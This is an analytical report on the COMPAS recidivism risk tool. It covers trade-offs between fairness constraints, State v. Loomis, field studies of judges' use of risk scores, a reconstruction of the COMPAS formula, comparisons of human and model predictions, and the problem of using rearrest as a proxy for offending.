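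Predictive equality requires equal false positive rates across groups. The best rule that meets it detains everyone in a group whose risk is above some threshold, and the thresholds will usually differ between groups. Suppose a court instead detains ten people with a 10% risk while releasing others in the same group with a 50% risk. If it releases the ten, it frees nine people who would not have committed a violent crime. It can then detain 18 people with a 50% risk, nine of whom would not have committed one either, and the false positive rate stays the same. The court fails to prevent one crime but prevents nine others. Any rule that detains lower-risk people while releasing higher-risk people in the same group can be improved in this way.

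Using a different threshold for each group reduces public safety. If the threshold were 20% for Black defendants and 10% for white defendants, the court would release a Black defendant with a 19% risk and detain a white defendant with an 11% risk. Detaining the first and releasing the second would prevent more violence with the same number of jail beds, but it would violate the fairness constraint.

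To estimate how large the loss is, Corbett-Davies and colleagues used ProPublica's Broward data on 3,377 Black and white defendants. They trained their own risk model to predict violent rearrest within two years, without using race. Its AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.73 for the COMPAS violence score. Each decision rule they compared detained 30% of defendants, the share whom COMPAS had scored 5 or higher. The results are averages over 100 random splits of the data into training and test sets.

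| Constraint | Detainees whom a single threshold would release | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| **Statistical parity** | 17% | 9% |
| **Predictive equality** | 14% | 7% |
| **Conditional statistical parity** | 10% | 4% |

In a county with 1,000 defendants, each rule would detain 300. Predictive equality would replace 42 of the 300 with people at lower risk. If the defendants released under a single threshold would have committed 60 violent crimes, the 7% increase would mean about four more such crimes.

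Under the single threshold, 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants were detained. Among those with no violent rearrest, the figures were 32% and 14%. A policymaker therefore has to decide whether closing this 18-point gap in needless detention is worth roughly 7% more violent crime.

The 7% is a rough figure. The outcome covers two years, but pretrial detention usually ends much sooner, so some of the crimes counted as prevented would have happened after the trial anyway. The estimates come from one county, and the published table gives no margins of error. The estimates are also based on arrests instead of crimes, which matters if the police catch offenders of one race more often.

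Race-specific thresholds would also be hard to defend in court. Corbett-Davies and colleagues expect American courts to apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, to a rule that released a Black defendant and detained an equally risky white one. Yet an unintended racial gap in penalties, which such thresholds would be designed to remove, is also hard to challenge in court.

They suggest better data, milder consequences for a high score, and raising the single threshold. A higher threshold would reduce needless detentions in every group, but the court would also release more people who go on to commit violent crimes.

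### Why error rates depend on the spread of risk

A gap in false positive rates might suggest that a court is applying a stricter standard to one group. It is poor evidence of that. If the stated risks are correct, the false positive rate is

sum of (1 − p) over everyone detained ÷ sum of (1 − p) over everyone

The threshold determines who counts in the top line, but the bottom line includes everybody, however far below the threshold they are.

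In the invented group of 100 from the start of this report, 20 of the 60 people who were not rearrested had a higher-risk label, a false positive rate of 33%. Suppose the police add another 100 people to this group by arresting them for trivial offences. Each has a 5% risk of rearrest, and the court labels them all low risk and releases them. On average, 95 of them are not rearrested, so the false positive rate falls to 20 out of 155, or 13%, even though the court treats everyone in the original group as before. A county could therefore lower its false positive rate for Black defendants by arresting more low-risk Black people.

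This can happen even when base rates are equal, as with Hedden's coins. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated two groups with the same average risk but more high-risk people in one. Under a single threshold, that group had a higher detention rate and a higher false positive rate.

Economists who study discrimination call this the problem of infra-marginality. A double standard affects people close to the threshold, who would receive a different decision under the other group's rule, but detention rates and false positive rates average over many people far from it. The Broward error rates therefore do not show that COMPAS applied a stricter standard to Black defendants, though the difference in average penalties would still be real, whatever its cause. Researchers can read an algorithm's threshold from its rules, but they have to infer a human judge's.

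A single threshold with calibrated scores does not guarantee fair treatment either. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant. In both races, 20% of defendants reoffend. The official detains anyone whose risk score is above 30%. The official uses prior arrests to give Black defendants scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores prior arrests for white defendants and gives them all a score of 20%. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, but the official detains only Black defendants.

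The example resembles redlining, in which lenders denied loans to creditworthy minority applicants by judging them only on their neighbourhoods. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had deliberately designed a risk tool this way, but a careless choice of questions could have a similar effect. Ruling this out for COMPAS requires inspecting how it calculates its scores, which Northpointe did not allow.

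### *State v. Loomis*

That secrecy was one of the issues in the leading court decision on COMPAS, the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*. The court issued it on 13 July 2016, five days after Northpointe replied to ProPublica. Wisconsin's corrections department had adopted COMPAS statewide in 2012.

Prosecutors alleged that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His presentence report included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk of pretrial, general and violent recidivism. The report also contained a warning that risk scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether an offender should go to prison. The prosecutor cited the scores as factors in the sentence anyway. The trial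 judge, Scott Horne, ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". He sentenced Loomis to a total of six years in confinement and five under supervision.

Loomis argued that using the scores had denied him due process, the constitutional right to fair legal procedure. He said that Northpointe's secrecy kept him from checking the scores' accuracy, that the scores were based on data about groups instead of on him as an individual, and that they took his sex into account. He made no equal protection claim, so the court did not have to decide whether unequal error rates by race made using the scores unlawful.

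The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. On secrecy, it said that Loomis could check the report's list of 21 questions and answers about his record and could dispute the resulting scores. This answers the objection only in part, because a defendant who can't see how the answers are weighted can correct a wrong one but can't tell how much it mattered or whether the formula makes sense.

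The court accepted that a sentence decided by the score would raise due process problems, because the score relies on group data. According to corrections department guidance cited in the opinion, an offender who is young and unemployed, was first arrested early in life and has failed under supervision before will score medium or high for violence, even with no violent offence on record. The court also held that taking sex into account made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that his sex influenced his sentence.

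The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, when assessing whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision, and when setting the terms of that supervision. They may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The scores also may not be the deciding factor in whether supervision in the community would be safe, and the judge has to give independent reasons for the sentence. Every presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must set out these limits and give five warnings:

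- Northpointe has withheld how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores, on the ground that they are proprietary.
- The scores use group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk person.
- Some studies have questioned whether the scores rate a disproportionate number of minority offenders as higher risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin. Such tools need regular monitoring and new norms as populations change.
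- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

The line between permitted and forbidden uses is hard to follow in practice. A judge who relies partly on the score to divert a low-risk offender from prison, or to conclude that supervision would be unsafe, is using it to help decide whether to imprison the offender.

The warning about race is also difficult to act on because it gives judges no estimate of how large the problem is and no guidance on what to do about it. In Broward, a higher-risk label was about as reliable for Black defendants as for white ones, so a judge who lowered every Black defendant's score would have made the scores less accurate as predictions of rearrest. The warning might still lead judges to rely less on scores for all defendants.

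The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence, concluding that Judge Horne had given the COMPAS score little or no weight. Horne had said at a later hearing that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS. The court's conclusion relies heavily on his account of his own reasoning, given after Loomis had challenged it. *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, a web page by the company equivant, correctly presents the ruling as affirming the use of COMPAS in sentencing, but the court described its own approach as "circumscribing its use".

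### What judges do with risk scores

Field studies offer better evidence than judges' own accounts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Their evidence includes Jodi Viljoen and colleagues' meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, which found that the tools were associated with less incarceration (an odds ratio of 0.63) and less reoffending (0.85). At that odds ratio for incarceration, a rate of 50% would fall to 39%, a substantial change if the effect is real. But Viljoen and colleagues judged more than half of the studies to have a serious risk of bias. A separate review of 21 articles by Spencer Lawson and colleagues found little evidence that the tools affected racial disparities, and also found few good studies.

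#### Sentencing in Virginia

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied sentencing in Virginia, which added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines in the early 2000s. The state used its own tools instead of COMPAS. It wanted to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, and to allow longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders. Judges could ignore the guidelines' recommendations.

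Stevenson and Doleac tested whether judges responded to the scores by comparing people just on either side of a cutoff, who are almost identical in risk but for whom the guidelines recommend different sentences. Nonviolent offenders who just qualified for a recommendation of diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Sex offenders just above their cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than those just below it, and their sentences were 34% longer. The scores therefore affected sentences, but judges often overruled them, and fewer than half of the nonviolent offenders recommended for diversion received it.

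A second comparison measured the policy's overall effect by setting the change in outcomes for offenders covered by the new tools against the change for those who were not. For nonviolent offenders, neither the incarceration rate nor the average sentence changed overall, because shorter sentences for low scorers offset longer ones for high scorers. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, although it should have if the scores had helped judges lock up riskier people. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) likewise report no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

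Age explains part of this result. Young people have high risk scores, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young offenders less to blame. The tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants and lengthened their sentences by 12%. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, the increases were 15 points and 53%. The judges may have understood the risk and decided that other things mattered more, so their departures from the scores were not necessarily errors of prediction.

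It also helps explain why real tools have achieved less than simulations predicted. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues, who estimated that crime could fall by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%, if an algorithm made bail decisions instead of judges.

Incarceration rates and average sentences for sex offenders fell after the state introduced a tool that could only recommend longer sentences, the opposite of what it intended. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges were more lenient because a low score helped them defend their decision against the public backlash they can face when someone they release reoffends. Judges mentioned fear of a backlash in interviews, but the study did not test the explanation directly.

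Racial disparities did not measurably change in the state as a whole, although the estimates could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence length for Black defendants. Disparities grew in the courts where the scores had the most influence. Black defendants there had higher scores on average, and judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores.

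#### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) has the strongest design. It analysed interim results from a randomised trial with 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial tool that uses age and nine facts about criminal history. A formula combines its scores with local policy to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases the person without a deposit. The judge saw the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the cases.

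| | Recommendation not shown | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge and tool both chose a signature bond** | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| **Judge and tool both chose cash bail** | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| **Judge chose a signature bond, tool chose cash bail** | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| **Judge chose cash bail, tool chose a signature bond** | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Seeing the recommendation raised judges' agreement with it from 69.9% to 75.5%, so most of the agreement would have happened without the tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but that figure matches the rate for judges who had not seen them. The share of people required to pay cash bail hardly changed, at 25.2% without the recommendation and 25.6% with it.

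It is harder to determine whether the decisions improved, because nobody can observe what a person given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, a commentary on the study, says this selective labels problem arises because the data come from the same decision system that researchers hope to improve.

Random assignment partly solves this problem because, on average, both halves of the trial contain the same share of people who would cause no trouble on a signature bond. Suppose the judge gives signature bonds to 60 such people per 100 cases without the tool and to 63 with it. Then three fewer people per 100 cases must have received cash bail needlessly with the tool, even though nobody can identify them. The same method gives the change in the overall error rate.

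Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's errors for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. The result was similar for men and women and for white and non-white defendants. The estimates were fairly precise, so a large improvement is unlikely, at least in this county.

The tool alone would have been harsher than the judge, recommending cash bail in about 36% of cases. It would have imposed more needless cash bail, especially on non-white defendants. This counts against the recommendation more than against the scores, because the formula sets the cash bail threshold and the county could have chosen a higher one.

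#### Differences between judges

Averages can hide judges who use the tools well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a study by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang of 62 bail judges who could overrule an algorithm, some of whom did better than its recommendations. These judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The less successful judges more often jailed people with out-of-state addresses, although such an address was a weak predictor of misconduct. This suggests that some judges notice useful facts the algorithm lacks while others are distracted by irrelevant ones, but the sample of judges is small.

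The MinMax penalty model assumes that the risk label determines the penalty, but in Virginia a recommendation based on the score changed the chance of incarceration by only about 6 percentage points at the cutoff. If a higher-risk label had the same effect in Broward, the 21.4-point gap in false positive rates would add about 1.3 points to the racial gap in incarceration among people who were not rearrested. Nobody has shown that the effect in Broward was this size, and people near a cutoff in Virginia may not be typical.

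The model also assumes that judges react to a label the same way regardless of the defendant's race, which was not true in the Virginia courts where the scores had most influence. If a higher-risk label added ten days for Black defendants and eight for white defendants, the gap among people without a rearrest would grow from 2.1 to 2.6 days.

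## What COMPAS computes and whether simpler methods match it

Northpointe has published an outline of the COMPAS formula but keeps the weights secret. Some researchers have tried to reconstruct the rest of the formula from the Broward County scores. Others doubt that courts need COMPAS, because a calculation using only age and criminal record predicts rearrest about as well.

### The published part of the formula

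The company's 2019 guide gives the raw score for violent recidivism as a weighted sum of five parts:

violence score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocational and educational problems + w₅ × history of noncompliance

Each w is one of the secret weights. Age and age at first arrest have minus signs, so the score falls as either rises. The other three parts are subscales, each summarising several questionnaire items. The company reveals which items belong to each subscale but not how it combines them.

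Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, counted the items behind the two recidivism scores.

| Subscale | Items | Score that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Criminal involvement** | 4 | General |
| **Substance abuse** | 10 | General |
| **Vocational and educational** | 12 | Both |
| **History of violence** | 9 | Violent |
| **History of noncompliance** | 5 | Violent |

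By this count, each score depends on at most 26 items plus the two ages, and the two scores together use at most 40 of the 137 items. Critics have often described COMPAS as a formula with 137 inputs. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a statement about a 2018 study described below, equivant called that figure "highly misleading" and said the risk assessment has "six inputs only". That number makes sense only if each subscale counts as one input, but the published equation would then have five inputs, and equivant did not list its six.

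The company is right that most of the questionnaire does not affect the risk scores. Its distinction between risk factors and "needs factors" is less clear, because the general recidivism score includes subscales for drug use and trouble finding work, which are both needs. Being out of work can therefore raise a defendant's risk score.

### How the score falls with age

Rudin and colleagues tested the published equation against ProPublica's data and extra court records from Broward. They did not have defendants' answers about jobs, schooling or drugs, so they looked at the lowest raw score at each age. A person arrested for the first time, with nothing adverse on any subscale, should have the lowest possible score for their age. If the equation is right, these lowest scores should lie on a straight line that slopes down with age.

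The lowest COMPAS scores at each age lie on a curve. For general recidivism, the lowest score falls by 0.056 points a year up to age 33, by 0.033 a year from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. The lowest violence score falls much faster at first, by 0.205 a year until about age 22. It falls by about 0.6 points between 18 and 21, but by less than 0.3 between 50 and 60.

These estimates are based on about 100 people for each score. They also depend on the assumption that, at most ages, at least one person in the data had the lowest possible value on the subscales the researchers could not see. The smoothness of the curve supports that assumption, because gaps in the data would have made it jagged.

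### Age and the race coefficient

ProPublica's regression on race sorted defendants into three age bands, treating everyone between 25 and 45 as the same age. In Broward, the median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants. On the reconstructed curve, the general score is 0.34 points lower at 33 than at 27. The fifth decile was only 0.20 points wide in the norm group from Northpointe's 2012 guide, so this difference could move a person one or two places on the ten-point scale. If Black defendants are younger than white defendants within a band, the race coefficient includes part of this age effect.

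That objection to the size of ProPublica's coefficient is sound. Rudin and colleagues also hypothesise that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known. They subtracted the age curve from each general score, then tried to predict the remainder using criminal history, with and without race. Adding race reduced the typical error of their most accurate method only from 0.521 to 0.506.

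Such a small improvement is compatible with a sizeable average difference between the groups. In the linear model, the typical error fell from 0.573 to 0.562, so the mean squared error fell by 0.0125. If the groups were equal in size, a gap of g between their averages would add g²/4 to the variance, and a drop of 0.0125 would correspond to a gap of about 0.22, or roughly one decile near the middle of the scale. The real groups differ in size, so this is a rough estimate. Differences in the missing answers about work and drugs could produce such a gap even if the formula does not use race. The reconstruction therefore makes "45 percent more likely" unreliable, but it does not establish that Black and white defendants of the same age and record get the same scores.

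Age alone can also produce unequal error rates. Rudin and colleagues tried a rule that predicts rearrest for everyone aged 24 or under and nobody else. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants, and its false negative rate was about 10 points higher for white defendants. Those gaps are about half the size of those ProPublica found for COMPAS.

They argue that this also undermines ProPublica's error tables, because ProPublica adjusted for age in its regression and so must have considered age a legitimate factor. That does not follow, because the tables show how many people received the wrong label, and those counts are correct whatever caused the errors.

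### Low scores for people with long records

Some Broward defendants with long records had very low violence scores. One man with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, scored 1. Another defendant scored 1 despite an earlier charge of attempted first-degree murder, and later faced charges of kidnapping and armed sexual battery. COMPAS leaves out the current charge, so a person with no record who is charged with kidnapping can score 1 by design. In the published equation, however, a violent past can only raise the score. Rudin and colleagues conclude that these defendants' low scores should be impossible unless somebody entered the wrong information or left some out.

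Errors in the public data are another possible explanation. ProPublica found that about 4% of the matches it checked between scores and criminal records were wrong. Matching one person's score to another person's long record would produce this pattern, and a search for the most glaring cases among thousands of people would tend to find such mistakes. The cases are a good reason to audit the scores, but they do not prove that the scores were wrong.

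The case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner denied parole after a miscalculated COMPAS score, is better evidence. He noticed the error on his form only afterwards, and he could not show that it had changed his score because he could not see the formula.

If each of the 137 items on the questionnaire had a 1% chance of being wrong, and errors were independent, the average form would have 1.4 wrong entries and a quarter of forms would have none. Rudin and colleagues' suggestion that a 1% error rate could put several wrong entries on almost everyone's questionnaire is therefore too pessimistic. Still, about 23% of people would have at least one error among the 26 items behind the violence score, which is a lot for a form that can affect someone's release.

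### Northpointe's reply and the rejoinder

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, replying for Northpointe, called the equation in the guide an informal description for practitioners and said that transformations of the variables were beyond its scope. They seem to concede the main finding, that the score does not fall linearly with age. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote this reply in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* and respond that a reader would naturally take an equation literally.

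Two of Northpointe's technical objections are stronger. Rudin and colleagues compared models with and without age to check that they had removed its effect, but both sets of models still included age at first arrest. They reply that they could find no effect of that variable. Northpointe also said that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. When they switched to arrests, they found a somewhat clearer link between criminal record and the general score. Their original conclusion that COMPAS depends only weakly on criminal history may therefore be partly due to their use of charges.

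Jackson and Mendoza said that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its variables, logic and scoring. Rudin and colleagues point out that defendants do not have this access, as *Loomis* showed. They also report that Northpointe described the model as logistic regression on a small set of transformed variables, and that it was trying to publish the model under a patent. They ask why a court should pay for the model if it is that simple.

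Rudin and colleagues cite work on the Broward data in which very short rules predicted rearrest as well as complex machine learning did. One rule predicts rearrest for men aged 19 or 20, for anyone aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. They don't recommend using it, but anyone can see what it does and object to it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that advanced machine learning still seems rare in real crime risk assessment, and suggest that its opacity may be one reason.

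### Four hundred volunteers and a two-variable model

The best-known comparison is *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College. They wrote short descriptions of 1,000 Broward defendants, giving seven facts such as age, sex, current charge and criminal record, but not race. They recruited 400 people online, most of whom had little or no expertise in criminal justice. Each participant read 50 descriptions and predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years, which gave 20 predictions per defendant.

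A typical participant was right about 63% of the time, slightly less often than COMPAS. When Dressel and Farid took the majority view of the 20 participants, accuracy rose to 67%. They also fitted a logistic regression to the whole Broward file using only age and the number of previous convictions, and it was as accurate as the majority view.

| | Majority of 20 people | Age and convictions only | COMPAS |
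|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | 67% | 67% | 65% |
| **False positive rate, Black defendants** | 37% | 46% | 40% |
| **False positive rate, white defendants** | 27% | 25% | 25% |
| **False negative rate, Black defendants** | 29% | 22% | 31% |
| **False negative rate, white defendants** | 40% | 46% | 48% |

The COMPAS figures are for the 1,000 defendants the participants judged, so they differ slightly from ProPublica's. All three methods produced the same racial pattern, although neither the participants nor the regression had information about defendants' race. A second group of 400 people, who did see the defendants' race, performed about the same.

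If the 20 people judging each defendant had made independent mistakes, the majority would have been right about 88% of the time. It was right only 67% of the time, which means that people tended to be wrong about the same defendants. The information they had about those defendants was misleading, so asking more people would not have helped. This suggests that accuracy is limited mostly by how well age and criminal record predict reoffending. COMPAS uses more information than that but was no more accurate.

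equivant objected that Dressel and Farid had probably built and tested their two-variable model on the same data, which would exaggerate its accuracy. In fact they tested it on defendants whom they had left out when fitting it. A narrower version of the objection is fair: the model learned from Broward defendants and COMPAS did not, so the model had a home advantage. equivant also welcomed the result as confirmation that COMPAS reaches an AUC of 0.70, the accepted standard for such tools. That defends its accuracy but gives a county no reason to buy it.

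*A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, published in the journal Federal Probation, drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. Its full title describes the algorithm as more accurate than humans and as good as a group of 20. The comparison with individuals is more realistic, since a bail hearing has one judge. The rejoinder also argues that risk assessment has purposes beyond predicting whether someone will reoffend. Neither point explains what COMPAS adds to age and criminal record.

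### Human prediction under other conditions

Dressel and Farid told participants after each answer whether it was right. Judges get no such feedback and may never learn what happened to a defendant. In 2020 Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment, which Route Fifty covered in *AI pulls ahead in recidivism prediction* (2020). Under the original conditions, people and algorithms again did about equally well. The algorithms did better on three other sets of data, and their lead was largest when participants received no feedback. They also did better when both they and the participants had more facts about each defendant. The original experiment therefore made human judgement look better than it is, although its finding about the two-variable model stands.

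People and COMPAS could be equally accurate and still disagree about many defendants. *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (2018) compared their scores for the same 1,000 defendants. The correlation between human and COMPAS scores was 0.52, compared with 0.93 between the scores of participants who knew the defendants' race and those who did not. People were better at identifying defendants who reoffended, and COMPAS was better at identifying those who did not. This is probably partly because people gave higher scores on average (5.1 against 4.6 out of 10).

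Such disagreement raises the hope that a person and a model together could outperform either alone. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, tested one way of combining them on Dressel and Farid's 20,000 human predictions. One person and a model decide separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. If people are right with probability p, the model with probability q, and all their mistakes are independent, the combination is right with probability

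pq + p²(1 − q) + p(1 − p)q

With p at 63% and q at 67%, this gives 71%. In practice, the combination beat a majority vote of three people by 2.3 percentage points and needed 44% fewer human decisions, but it was less accurate than the model alone. The model, a logistic regression, made too many of the same mistakes as the participants for either to correct the other.

### When equally accurate models disagree

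If many models predict equally well, a person's label might depend on which one an agency chose. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) used data from RisCanvi to measure how often this happens. Prisons in Catalonia have used RisCanvi since 2009. It uses 43 facts about a prisoner to predict a return to prison on a new sentence within five years of release. Staff consider its risk levels when preparing decisions on parole and prison conditions.

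Singh and Castillo built 78 simple points-based models with nearly the same accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups. The models weighted the same facts quite differently, yet two chosen at random made the same prediction for 91% of the people released in 2019. All 78 models made the same prediction for nearly 70% of those people.

Equal accuracy did not guarantee this agreement. If a large set of models has an average error rate of e, the average agreement between pairs can be as low as about 1 − 2e(1 − e). With an error rate of 35%, roughly that of Singh and Castillo's basic model, the minimum is about 54%. Earlier researchers often found substantial disagreement between models on the COMPAS data. The Catalan models may have agreed more because Singh and Castillo required all of them to keep error rates similar across groups and to lower the risk score when a prisoner made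 progress in rehabilitation.

The remaining 30% of people mostly had scores close to the cutoff. For them, Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest risk that any of the models assigns, on the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. The following numbers come from applying their published error rates to 1,000 released people, of whom 290 return to prison.

| | Wrongly flagged | Missed |
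|---|---|---|
| **RisCanvi as now used** | 37 | 244 |
| **Complex machine-learning model** | 331 | 35 |
| **One points-based model** | 305 | 49 |
| **Lowest risk from 78 models** | 197 | 90 |

Compared with a single points-based model, the lowest-risk policy wrongly flags 108 fewer people but misses 41 more who return to prison. Singh and Castillo acknowledge that missing more people harms public safety. They also acknowledge that the policy scores different people with different models, though each score still comes from one model that staff can inspect.

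Some of the benefit may come from being more lenient. More than half of the people in the training data had returned to prison, compared with 29% of those in the test data, so the models initially predicted reoffending too often. Raising the cutoff of a single model would also have reduced needless flags. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of people correctly classified among those who returned to prison and the share among those who did not, barely changed, at 70.6% against 70.0%. The better argument for the policy is that prisoners classified as low risk by one valid model should not stay in prison because the agency chose a different one.

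### Language models

Early tests gave language models much the same facts that Dressel and Farid had given people. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) gave each model 50 Broward cases with their outcomes, then asked about new ones. On its fairness measure, the largest models did slightly worse than COMPAS. *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (Mallari and colleagues, 2024) compared generative models with people and conventional models. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) reports that the language models generally did worse, and that prompts meant to reduce bias sometimes had unintended effects.

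A language model's general knowledge of crime adds little when the model is given only the usual variables. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to predict reoffending among defendants in a sentencing trial. Its predictions added nothing to what the trial's existing variables already explained. The model relied mainly on past arrests and convictions, which did not predict reoffending in that group.

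Language models may be more useful when they can read material that a conventional model cannot use. In *Computational Clinical Judgment*, Laqueur and Copus (2026) gave seven language models the transcripts of 113 parole hearings and asked them to estimate each person's risk of rearrest. For comparison, the researchers trained a machine-learning model on 4,000 cases with 91 administrative variables. OpenAI's GPT-5 outperformed the machine-learning model without special training on arrest outcomes.

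This is the most promising result for language models so far, but the sample is so small that a difference of five percentage points in accuracy amounts to six people. The two methods also had different information, so GPT-5's advantage may have come more from the transcripts than from better reasoning. A bail hearing may last only minutes, so it would give GPT-5 much less to read.

Unlike COMPAS, GPT-5 can also give reasons for a prediction, but Laqueur and Copus found that those reasons did not reliably explain its predictions. A prisoner could therefore rebut every reason without addressing what produced the score.

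## Rearrest as a measure of reoffending

Nearly all the results so far measure rearrest rather than reoffending. If the police catch offenders of one race more often than offenders of another, the fairness measures in the dispute shift in different directions.

### How a crime becomes a data point

A new crime appears in ProPublica's data only if somebody reports it or the police discover it, the police arrest a suspect, the jail books that person, and the county court records a charge. The court and jail records came from Broward County, so an arrest in another county would usually be missing.

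Most violent crimes are missing from arrest data because victims don't report them to the police. In 2019, victims reported about two in five, according to a national survey cited in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021). Reporting rates are generally higher when the victim is Black. Most drug offences go unreported, so arrests for them depend on where the police patrol and whom they search.

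Race can also affect what happens after a crime is reported. Witnesses who distrust the police may refuse to help them, and officers may put less effort into some neighbourhoods. Officers and prosecutors have discretion over charges. Some arrests are mistakes but still appear in the data as reoffending.

The same process also produces the criminal records that risk tools use as inputs. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) quotes Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans. In her experience, three past arrests on a Black man's record suggested only that he had been living in the city, while three on a white man's record suggested that he was "really bad news".

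### Equal offending with unequal arrests

Two invented groups, E and F, each contain 1,000 people, 400 of whom commit a new crime. A tool labels 400 people in each group higher risk, and 280 of them offend. The tool's error rates in predicting offending are therefore the same for both groups. The police arrest 60% of the offenders in Group E and 80% of those in Group F, regardless of their labels, and arrest nobody by mistake.

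| | Group E | Group F |
|---|---|---|
| **Base rate, offences** | 40% | 40% |
| **Base rate, arrests** | 24% | 32% |
| **Positive predictive value, offences** | 70% | 70% |
| **Positive predictive value, arrests** | 42% | 56% |
| **False positive rate, offences** | 20% | 20% |
| **False positive rate, arrests** | 31% | 26% |
| **False negative rate, either measure** | 30% | 30% |

In each group, 120 people with the higher-risk label commit no crime. An analyst who uses arrests to measure reoffending also counts as false positives the labelled offenders whom the police never catch, 112 in Group E and 56 in Group F. Group E has more of them because the police catch fewer of its offenders, but the analyst would conclude that the tool is too harsh on Group E. The false negative rate stays the same only because labelled and unlabelled offenders are equally likely to be caught.

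A company could fix the apparent fault by calibrating the tool to arrests. People with the higher-risk label would then get a score of 42% in Group E and 56% in Group F. A court that detained everyone above 50% would lock up 400 people from Group F and nobody from Group E, although the two sets of people are equally likely to offend. In general,

risk of arrest = risk of offending × chance that the police arrest an offender

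A score of 48% means an 80% risk of offending in Group E and a 60% risk in Group F. The tool passes the test of calibration within groups, but the test uses rearrest as the outcome when it should use offending.

Zhang and Coston describe an example from medicine, a widely used American algorithm that predicted patients' healthcare costs as a stand-in for their needs. Its cost predictions were well calibrated by race, but Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

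The same arithmetic shows how much the Broward results depend on arrest rates. The table below is calculated from ProPublica's counts, assuming that the police arrest 90% of reoffenders of one race and 75% of the other.

| | As recorded | Black reoffenders caught more often | White reoffenders caught more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False positive rate, Black defendants** | 45% | 41% | 30% |
| **False positive rate, white defendants** | 23% | 15% | 21% |
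| **Higher-risk label correct, Black defendants** | 63% | 70% | 84% |
| **Higher-risk label correct, white defendants** | 59% | 79% | 66% |

If the police catch Black reoffenders more often than white ones, the label exaggerates Black defendants' risk relative to white defendants', and Northpointe's defence fails. The gap in false positive rates also grows from 21 percentage points to 26. If the police catch white reoffenders more often, the gap shrinks to 9 points, and the label understates Black defendants' relative risk by more than it does in Northpointe's own figures. These are rough illustrations, because people with high scores probably offend more often and so have more chances to be caught.

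### How closely arrests follow offending

Fogliato and colleagues studied about 3.5 million violent crimes that police in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Each crime had one offender and one victim, each recorded as Black or white. The table gives the share of these crimes that led to an arrest.

| | Black offenders | White offenders |
|---|---|---|
| **Murder** | 67% | 73% |
| **Rape** | 25% | 27% |
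| **Robbery** | 19% | 36% |
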